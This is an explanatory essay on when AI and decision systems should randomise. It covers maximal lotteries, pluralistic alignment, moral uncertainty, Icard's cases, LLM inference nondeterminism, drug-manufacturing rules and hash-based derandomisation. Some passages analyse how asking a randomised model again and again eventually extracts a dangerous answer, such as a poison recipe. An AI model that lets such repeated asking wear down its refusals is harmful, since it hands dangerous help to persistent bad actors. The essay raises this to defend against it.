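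The maximal lottery is still not a method for representing minorities. If 51% of users prefer X and 49% prefer Y, it gives everyone X. Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that beats all the others. They also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, assuming that people's rankings are partly random. Khalaf and colleagues computed the maximal lottery over models using real votes from LMArena, a website where people compare models' replies, and found that it put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

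The maximal lottery can also change abruptly when the mix of users shifts slightly. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer the first of three models to the second and the second to the third, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. All the margins are 0.6. If 51% of users speak English, the maximal lottery always picks the first model. If 49% do, it picks the first and third about half the time each. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose choosing the lottery with the best result for whichever group it serves worst. On the LMArena votes, this method spread the probability over four models. It raised the win rate in the worst-served language group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones.

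### One user gets one answer

With three equal groups, a model that always answers X gives group 1 its first choice, group 3 its second and group 2 its last. The lottery gives every user their first, second and last choices a third of the time each. This treats the groups equally ex ante, but ex post it does no better than always answering X, because a third of users still get their last choice, though they are no longer always the users in group 2.

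Answers, unlike donor kidneys, aren't scarce. A model can give X to Ann and Y to Bob, so finding out which answer each of them wants would be better than a lottery. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a simple way to do this, in which the model draws several answers and the user picks one. With k answers and the right training, the model can win at least k/(k+1) of comparisons with any rival that gives a single answer. That is two thirds for two answers and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. A model trained with Nash learning may still win only about half of comparisons however many answers it offers, because once it has settled on the majority's favourite, its extra draws are all copies.

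A lottery causes the least trouble with taste and style, where a user who dislikes a poem's tone can ask for another poem. Halpern and colleagues suggest that drawing from several policies can be particularly valuable in creative work, because it stops a model from repeating a few high-scoring replies. The model should still draw one policy for the whole poem rather than a new one for each line.

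Choosing answers in proportion to how many people believe them produces errors on factual questions. If a tenth of people believe that the Earth is flat, a model that says so a tenth of the time is wrong a tenth of the time. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that a model answering factual questions should always give its best answer. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always predicting heads is right 60% of the time, but predicting heads at random on 60% of tosses is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If a user needs to know how uncertain the result is, the model can say "60% heads".

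Lotteries also work badly for dangerous requests. If users disagree about whether a model should explain how to make a poison, and it explains a third of the time, anyone who asks ten times has a 98% chance of getting the recipe. For a persistent user, a lottery meant as a compromise between refusing and helping is almost the same as helping.

### When 5% want what the rest find intolerable

Suppose 5% of people think parents should beat a disobedient child, and the other 95% find this advice intolerable. Under random dictatorship, the model would give it to about one in 20 parents who ask how to discipline a child. If a million parents asked, about 50,000 would receive it, and about 47,500 of those would find it intolerable.

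A maximal lottery would never select this advice, because the advice loses to every alternative by 90 percentage points. But it would give everyone an answer that 51% prefer and 49% find intolerable, because it depends only on how many people prefer each answer, not on how strongly the others object.

A developer therefore has to remove unacceptable answers before holding any lottery, and preferences alone don't determine which ones to remove. Removing every answer that anyone objects to would leave few answers to contested questions, while requiring a majority to object would keep an answer that 49% of users find intolerable. Popularity is also the wrong test in this case, because the main reason to exclude advice to beat children is that it would hurt them, and they are not among the users whose preferences the company collected. The model can still tell a parent that some people believe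 in beating children, and why, without recommending it.

### Twelve models and 25 doctors

Doctors often disagree about what to recommend even when each option is medically reasonable. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 such cases with a language model's help and had two doctors review each one. In one case, the choice was between holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will and discharging them. Twenty-five American doctors each made one recommendation per case. Twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1.

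The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the answers favour one option,

H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The doctors' median across the cases was 0.855, which is about the value for an 18-to-7 split. Eleven of the 12 models had a median of 0, so each gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models' recommendations also didn't vary more on cases that divided the doctors more.

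Sensitivity to wording doesn't seem to undermine this result. When the researchers reworded the cases, three models changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% when they were given the same text again. Reversing the ethical considerations in a case raised the rate to 23%.

The models were less uniform as a group. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to four values, including the patient's autonomy. The doctors together gave autonomy a weight of about 44%, but four of the models gave it between 6% and 13%. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can see another, but a hospital that used one of these four models for every patient would apply its unusual priorities thousands of times.

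However, the doctors' entropy measures disagreement among 25 people who each answered once, while a model's entropy measures variation across ten answers from one system. If each doctor would also have given the same answer every time, the models were as consistent as individual doctors, and the doctors' variety came entirely from differences between them.

### Should one adviser imitate many?

One response is to train a model to reproduce a population's spread of opinion. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate this from two other aims, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model could describe the main positions that people hold. It could argue from a perspective the user specifies, such as the needs of people who have trouble walking. Or it could match the population, so that if 50% want a broad expansion,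 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change, it gives these answers in the same proportions. In symbols, the third aim is

P_model(answer | question) ≈ P_people(answer | question).

Matching makes sense when the task is to predict survey answers. *Demographic Pluralism*, a 2026 method for this purpose, collects answers from many demographic perspectives and combines them. On questions about global opinion, its distance from people's real answers was 8% to 26% smaller than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models of different communities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that Modular Pluralism assumes each of these models represents its community well, which is hard to test.

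An accurate overall figure can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal groups, one with 80% support for an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

Pairwise comparisons, the usual training data, may not reveal the spread. Suppose half of users rank the answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every comparison splits evenly, and Y is nobody's favourite. If the halves instead rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every comparison still splits evenly, but Y is now half the users' favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore settle for a method that estimates which population shares fit the data and gives each group's favourite at least some weight. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that games like the one in Nash learning can't in general guarantee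 an exact match to a chosen spread either.

Even a perfect match would be a poor way to advise patients. Suppose patients split 72% to 28% over a treatment, like the doctors in a typical case. A model that always recommends the more popular option gives 72% of patients the advice they would prefer. One that matches the split does so only 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60% of the time. Matching gives patients in the minority a 28% chance of getting the advice they favour, instead of none, but the draw doesn't depend on what each patient prefers. And if some of the 28% of doctors had misjudged the case, the model would be copying their mistakes.

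A group of doctors can be useful to patients because the doctors can consult each other and a patient can choose among them. A model that draws a new opinion for each patient reproduces the doctors' disagreement without either benefit. It also gives patients with the same illness advice based on conflicting priorities, somewhat as a checkerboard law does. The model would use the variety better by explaining both options and asking the patient which matters more to her. When she can't answer, a hospital could consult several models with different priorities, which Chandak and colleagues discuss, but someone would still have to decide which advice to follow.

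### One agent and several moral theories

A single agent can face a similar problem when it is unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal, called proportional chances, applies random dictatorship to theories instead of people. If the agent's credence in a theory (the probability it assigns to the theory being true) is 10%, it has a 10% chance of acting on that theory.

Suppose five patients will die without organ transplants, and a healthy visitor's organs could save them all. The agent running the hospital has a credence of 60% in a theory of rights, 30% in a theory of virtue and 10% in a crude utilitarianism that only adds up benefits. It can kill the visitor, cancel routine appointments so staff can search for donors, or carry on as normal. The invented numbers give each act's choiceworthiness, or how strongly each theory supports it.

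| | Utilitarianism (10%) | Rights (60%) | Virtue (30%) | Expected choiceworthiness | Proportional chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the visitor | 20 | −100 | −100 | −88 | 10% |
| Search for donors | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9.6 | 0% |
| Carry on as normal | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Under proportional chances, the agent kills the visitor one time in ten, although it is 90% confident in theories that condemn this. If it faced the same choice every day for a month, it would almost certainly kill someone. The lottery never selects the donor search, because no theory ranks it first, even though the search is better than the lottery on every theory. Under utilitarianism, the lottery averages 2 and the search scores 15, while under each of the other two theories the lottery averages −1 and the search scores 9.

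The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each theory's numbers by the agent's credence in that theory and choosing the act with the highest total. In this case, that act is the donor search. But the numbers must be comparable across theories, and it is unclear what could make a 20 in utilitarianism equal to a 20 in a theory of rights. If the utilitarian numbers were 200 times larger, killing the visitor would have the highest total, even with only 10% credence in utilitarianism. Proportional chances avoid this problem because they use only the top-ranked act from each theory.

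Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explore a third approach, in which the agent imagines representatives of the theories bargaining. A standard solution raises each theory's gain over what it would get without a deal to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, then picks the option with the highest product. Multiplying one theory's numbers by 200 doesn't change which option wins, so a theory can't dominate by assigning higher stakes. The result does depend on what the agent chooses as the fallback if there is no deal. If the fallback is the lottery, the bargain is to search for donors. If the fallback is for the hospital to carry on as normal, the representatives of rights and virtue have nothing to gain from a deal, so nothing changes.

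The usual argument from fairness doesn't support giving moral theories proportional chances. Bob has a complaint if the doctors never give him a chance of the kidney, but utilitarianism isn't a person, so nobody owes it a chance to decide. The visitor, however, has a very strong complaint about a one in ten chance of being killed. Before drawing, an agent could rule out acts that it is 90% confident are terribly wrong, but it would then have to compare how strongly the theories object to an act, which the lottery was meant to avoid.

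Nick Bostrom has suggested using the lottery only as a threat. He imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain believing that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes, but the agent then does whatever gets the most votes. Delegates for rights and virtue would have good reason to offer the donor search in exchange for the utilitarians' votes. If the talks failed, the hospital would carry on as normal and the visitor would be safe.

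## When a deterministic policy is enough, and when chance is needed

In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates bargain over a lottery that the agent never runs. An agent with a single reward to maximise can usually do without a lottery too. A standard theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy is optimal if the agent always sees the full state of its problem, has finitely many states and actions, gives later rewards slightly less weight, and faces no constraints. In each state, the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action, because the value of choosing at random is a weighted average of the actions' values and can't exceed the highest of them.

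The theorem doesn't cover Bob's wish for a fair chance, or a limit on expected cost. Chance may also help an agent that faces a clever opponent, has little memory, or is still learning what works. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, examines these cases and finds that an agent has good reason to randomise only when it has to act before it can work out anything better, or when it can't remember enough.

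### An opponent who predicts the choice

In matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Icard's version is a penalty kick. Suppose the kicker scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. If she always shoots right and he has noticed, she never scores. If she flips a coin to choose a side, she scores half the time whatever he does.

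An expected utility theorist can object that the coin is never better than a good guess. If the kicker thinks the goalkeeper will dive left 51% of the time, she should shoot right every time. Icard accepts this, but the kicker has no time to form a reliable estimate, and the goalkeeper may guess better than she does. The coin at least guarantees her an even chance of scoring.

Zollman considers agents who know only a range of probabilities and choose the option with the best worst case. Suppose the kicker knows that the goalkeeper dives left between 20% and 70% of the time. Shooting right scores at least 20% of the time, shooting left at least 30%, and flipping a coin exactly 50%, so the coin is strictly best by this rule. But once the coin lands, her guaranteed chance of scoring drops to 20% or 30%, even though the goalkeeper hasn't changed his plans, so this lottery too leaves her wanting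 to flip again.

Random inspections work like the kick. Suppose an inspector can visit one of ten factories each day. A factory saves 100 a day by skipping a safety check and is fined 1,500 if she catches it. If she publishes a timetable, each factory does the check only on the day of her visit. If she draws a factory at random each morning, skipping the check costs an average of 150 a day in fines, which is more than the 100 it saves. She has to draw from all ten every day. If she visited all ten in a random order before starting again, a factory she had just visited could skip the check without being fined for the rest of the round.

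People can also adapt to a rule for classifying them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which every deterministic rule is right only half the time. Suppose half of a school's applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a score of 1. A place is worth 10 to any of them, and raising a score from 1 to 2 without learning anything costs 6. If the school admits everyone who scores 2, the unqualified applicants all raise their scores and get in. If it instead admits a random half of those who score 2, raising a score brings an average benefit of 5 but still costs 6, so nobody does it. The school is then right about every unqualified applicant and half of the qualified ones, or 75% of applicants overall.

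*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) points out that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best deterministic one, because a randomised rule can put all its probability on one option. But the school's lottery fails if people can enter it twice. Two separate draws give a 75% chance of a place, worth 7.5, which makes faking a score worthwhile again.

### An agent that forgets

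The professor who can't tell two barns apart does better by randomising at each one. In an example from Icard, a driver will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each sign there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Each stop wears out the car more than the last, and K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stop | 70 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
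| Skip each sign with probability 10% | 27.4 |
| Stop 32 times and skip 3 | 27.1 |

The last policy is the best, and it is deterministic, but the driver has to count. If she remembers nothing and every sign looks the same, her only deterministic policies are the first two, and the random one is better than both. If the signs had numbers, she could skip signs 1, 2 and 3 without remembering anything. (Icard sets aside the danger to other people, which would be a better reason to stop.)

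Limited memory can also make it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with each equally likely, and an agent that can remember only its current guess has to say which. The best deterministic method starts by guessing 99% and switches permanently to 90% at the first tails. It is right 68% of the time after 100 flips and 57% after 200. By 500 flips it is barely above 50%, because even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails by then. A better method also switches to 90% at tails, but after each later heads it returns to 99% with a probability of about 3%. After a few dozen flips, it is right about 77% of the time, however many more follow.

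Drawing once at the start would not help here. After 500 flips, every deterministic method with this much memory does little better than chance, so a lottery among them does no better. The agent has to randomise again as the evidence arrives. Icard mentions a similar result for a restaurant owner who wants to count the different customers who came in during a year but can't keep a full list. With so little memory, no deterministic method gets close to the right number in every possible year, but a randomised method can.

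Most computer scientists now believe that chance doesn't also make some hard problems feasible to solve, though many once hoped it would. Icard's case for randomising depends on the agent having a small memory, so how often it applies to AI systems depends on what they can store. A triage system that can look up its earlier decisions, like the driver who can count, doesn't need to randomise for this reason.

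### Learning which option works

A diner who always orders the dish she knows will never find a better one. Suppose the familiar dish is worth 6, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. On her last visit she should order the familiar dish, because the new one averages only 5. If she has ten visits left, ordering the familiar dish every time is worth 60. Trying the new one first and then keeping whichever is better is worth

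½ × 100 + ½ × (0 + 9 × 6) = 77.

Trying the new dish first is a deterministic policy. Flipping a coin to decide whether to try it would average 68.5. The diner has to try dishes to learn about them, but doesn't have to choose them at random. Randomising becomes useful when there are many dishes, because exact planning soon becomes intractable. Picking each dish with a probability that reflects how good it seems is an easy rule to follow, and the diner eventually tries everything.

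Icard describes a clinical trial with four patients, two of whom have the only trait that could affect the result. A researcher who knows this should put one of them in each group. If she picked two patients at random for the treatment, there would be a one in three chance that both patients with the trait ended up in the same group, which would ruin the comparison. Researchers randomise because they don't know every trait that matters, and because they have to convince other people. A regulator has less reason to suspect that the researcher gave her favourite drug to the healthiest patients if the patients were assigned by coin toss.

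### Asking again until the answer changes

If a system gives a certain response with probability p, and each request gets a separate draw, the chance of seeing that response at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per request | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

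*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter that rejects each spam message with 99% probability, using a fresh random draw each time. A spammer who sends hundreds of copies can be confident that some will get through. A bank's customers can do the same with less effort. If the bank's system grants each request for a doubtful refund with 20% probability, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting it, so the lottery favours people with time to keep asking over people with good claims.

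A random policy also makes rare faults hard to trace. Suppose a system makes a serious error in one run out of 1,000. An engineer who repeats the case 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing the error again, so she may conclude that it never happened or that she has fixed it.

Randomness also makes audits harder. Suppose the triage system's log shows protocol A for a patient who was harmed, and an investigator runs the same case again and gets B. If the system were deterministic, the mismatch would prove that someone had changed the software, the record or the log, but if it flips a coin, she should expect a mismatch half the time even when everything works. The hospital can avoid this by storing the random number behind each decision, so that the investigator can repeat the calculation exactly.

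She can also check whether the recorded coin flips came up heads about half the time, but only if the variation has known probabilities. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reserves "stochastic" for variation that people can reason about with probability theory, and notes that software and hardware can add other kinds of variation.

### One response for everyone who sends the message

A language model usually can't verify who is writing to it, so its response to a message is in effect a policy for everyone who might send that message. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to think this way, by imagining all the people who might plausibly send a message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Anthropic adds that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one person in a thousand, or in a million,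 could use them to harm others.

This approach rarely justifies answering at random. Suppose 1,000 people ask which medicines are dangerous to combine. The answer would give 999 of them a benefit of 1 each, but the last person would use it to do 900 in harm. The table gives the total benefit, first if everyone asks once, and then if the dangerous person asks up to ten times while the others give up after one refusal.

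| Policy | Everyone asks once | The dangerous person asks ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 99 | 99 |
| Answer half the time | 49.5 | −400 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the lottery is halfway between the two deterministic policies, as the proof about harmless mixing predicts. In the last column, it is far worse than both, because it turns away half of the people who would benefit and still almost always gives the answer to the person it was meant to stop. A developer who could reasonably accept either deterministic policy should still reject the lottery.

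### Why the same input can give different outputs

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). A developer can also keep a higher temperature and fix the seed, the starting value from which the computer generates its random numbers, so that the draws repeat. The output often still varies between runs under either setting, although both should make it repeatable.

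The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but once two responses differ by one token, everything after it can differ.

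The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same batch would always give the same results, but a user doesn't control which other requests are in it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only the random draws, not these differences in arithmetic.

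*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the differences significantly affect tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly affect those with a probability near 0 or 1. The differences therefore matter most in close calls. This is harmless in an essay, but in a triage system, a small change in a close call can decide a patient's treatment.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical, but work that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Engineers have since reduced the slowdown. A version described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) was about 34% slower on average, and could also repeat its output at temperatures above zero if the user supplied a seed. But a single user could slow down everyone else. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026),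 a server handling eleven requests at once slowed by 56% when just one of them had to be deterministic. *CoRun* (August 2026) pads the batches so that they always have the same shape, and it handled between 15% and 324% more work than the earlier methods.

Answers can also change without batching. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), researchers sent requests one at a time, so other users' requests could not affect the answers. The answers still changed when the server reused saved calculations from earlier text, but repeated exactly when the researchers turned off this reuse. Companies also replace the model behind a product name, sometimes without telling users, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. A system that always gives the same answer to the same text may still give a different one to a paraphrase.

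Short answers vary less between runs than long ones because small differences have fewer chances to matter in a single verdict than in an answer of 1,000 tokens. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) repeated 50 requests to five online models that choose among fixed options, as Jev does, and got the same verdict 96% to 100% of the time. Even at 98% agreement, a bank that handled a million complaints would decide about 20,000 of them differently on a second run.

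### When regulators want identical answers

In 2025, European drug regulators consulted on draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing, which also appear as *Annex 22* of PIC/S, an international association of inspectors. The rules apply to deterministic models, which always give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use any other kind of model, and specifically not language models, in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

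A language model running at temperature zero on an ordinary server would fail the draft's test, because its output can depend on other users' requests. The test is meant to ensure that if a model passes inspection on 5,000 photographs of vials, the inspector knows what it will do with those photographs next year. She still won't know what it will do with a slightly darker photograph, so the draft separately requires test data that cover the full range of inputs and suggests that a model label a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

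The rule may change. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing language models, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) notice for a summer 2026 workshop. At the workshop, the agency asked experts how the rules could accommodate probabilistic models, and whether some critical decisions should exclude them regardless of safeguards. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

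The EU's AI Act sets a looser requirement, that high-risk systems be accurate and robust to an appropriate level and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This seems to concern a system's overall performance, so a well-tested lottery could probably meet it.

### Draws that stay fixed

A hospital can keep some benefits of chance and still give repeatable answers. For example, an official could toss a coin in public on 1 January to choose the protocol for every patient that year. Each protocol has an even chance, nobody can change the result by asking again, and anyone can check it. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) similarly makes a classifier's random choices once and reuses them, which leaves the guaranteed error rate unchanged under certain conditions on the data.

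As with any shared draw, a hidden flaw in the winning protocol would affect all of the year's patients, and the hospital would have no patients on the other protocol to compare them with. A single draw is also useless against an opponent, who can look up the result.

The hospital could instead make a separate, fixed draw for each patient. A computer hashes the patient's record number with a secret key, which scrambles them into a number between 0 and 1. Patients with a number below ½ get A, and the others get B. The same patient always gets the same number, so running her case again changes nothing, yet about half of the patients get each protocol. The bank could use the same method for doubtful refunds, so that a customer would have a 20% chance whether she asked once or ten times.

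The bank should hash the disputed transaction. If it hashed the text of the complaint, a customer could get a new draw by adding a space. It must also keep the key secret for as long as people could use it to predict or influence their results. Because a loss is permanent, the bank needs a way to hear a losing customer's appeal on the facts.

### Turning a stochastic classifier into a deterministic one

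Cotter and colleagues compare several deterministic replacements for a classifier that approves person x with probability f(x). The usual one approves person x whenever f(x) is above ½. This treats similar people alike but can badly distort the overall approval rate. If f(x) is 0.51 for everyone, the original classifier approves 51% of people and the replacement approves all of them.

Hashing preserves a stochastic classifier's overall results much better than a simple cutoff does. The deterministic classifier hashes each person's data to a number between 0 and 1, and outputs yes if f(x) is at least that number. Cotter and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets, trying to match stochastic classifiers trained to be about equally accurate for different groups. The simple cutoff did poorly on three of the six. On records of law students, the cutoff changed the main measure of accuracy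 by 0.099 on new data, while hashing changed it by 0.001.

Hashing works badly when many people have identical data. Suppose 30% of applicants have the same record, and the original policy approves half of them. Any deterministic rule has to approve all of them or none, so it changes the overall approval rate by 15 percentage points unless errors elsewhere cancel this out. When every case is slightly different, a rule can use the incidental details in place of a coin flip. Rozada and colleagues rely on a similar condition in their work on limits on expected cost, namely that no single state ever has a positive probability. Under that condition, deterministic policies can achieve everything that stochastic ones can.

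The drawback is that two people with almost the same data can get opposite answers, permanently. Cotter and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting similar people into clusters and giving everyone in a cluster the same number. Larger clusters treat more neighbours alike but make the overall rates less accurate, and someone has to decide who counts as similar. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* also aims for both accurate overall rates and similar treatment of similar people.

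| | Can asking again change the answer? | Do similar people get the same answer? | Do the overall rates stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw each time | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Yes if f(x) is above ½ | No | Usually | Often not |
| Hash of each person's data | No | Often not | Yes, unless many people have identical data |
| Hash of each cluster | No | Usually | Roughly |

Sometimes it matters little whether a policy is deterministic or randomised. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) takes the most likely answer, which may reduce accuracy or fairness, but one of its randomised classifiers is already so close to deterministic that any loss would be small.

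Hashing can even help against an opponent. The factory inspector could seal a copy of a secret key at the start of the year, choose each day's visit by hashing the date with that key, and publish the key at the end of the year. The factories couldn't have predicted her visits, and anyone could then check that she hadn't been sparing a friend's factory.
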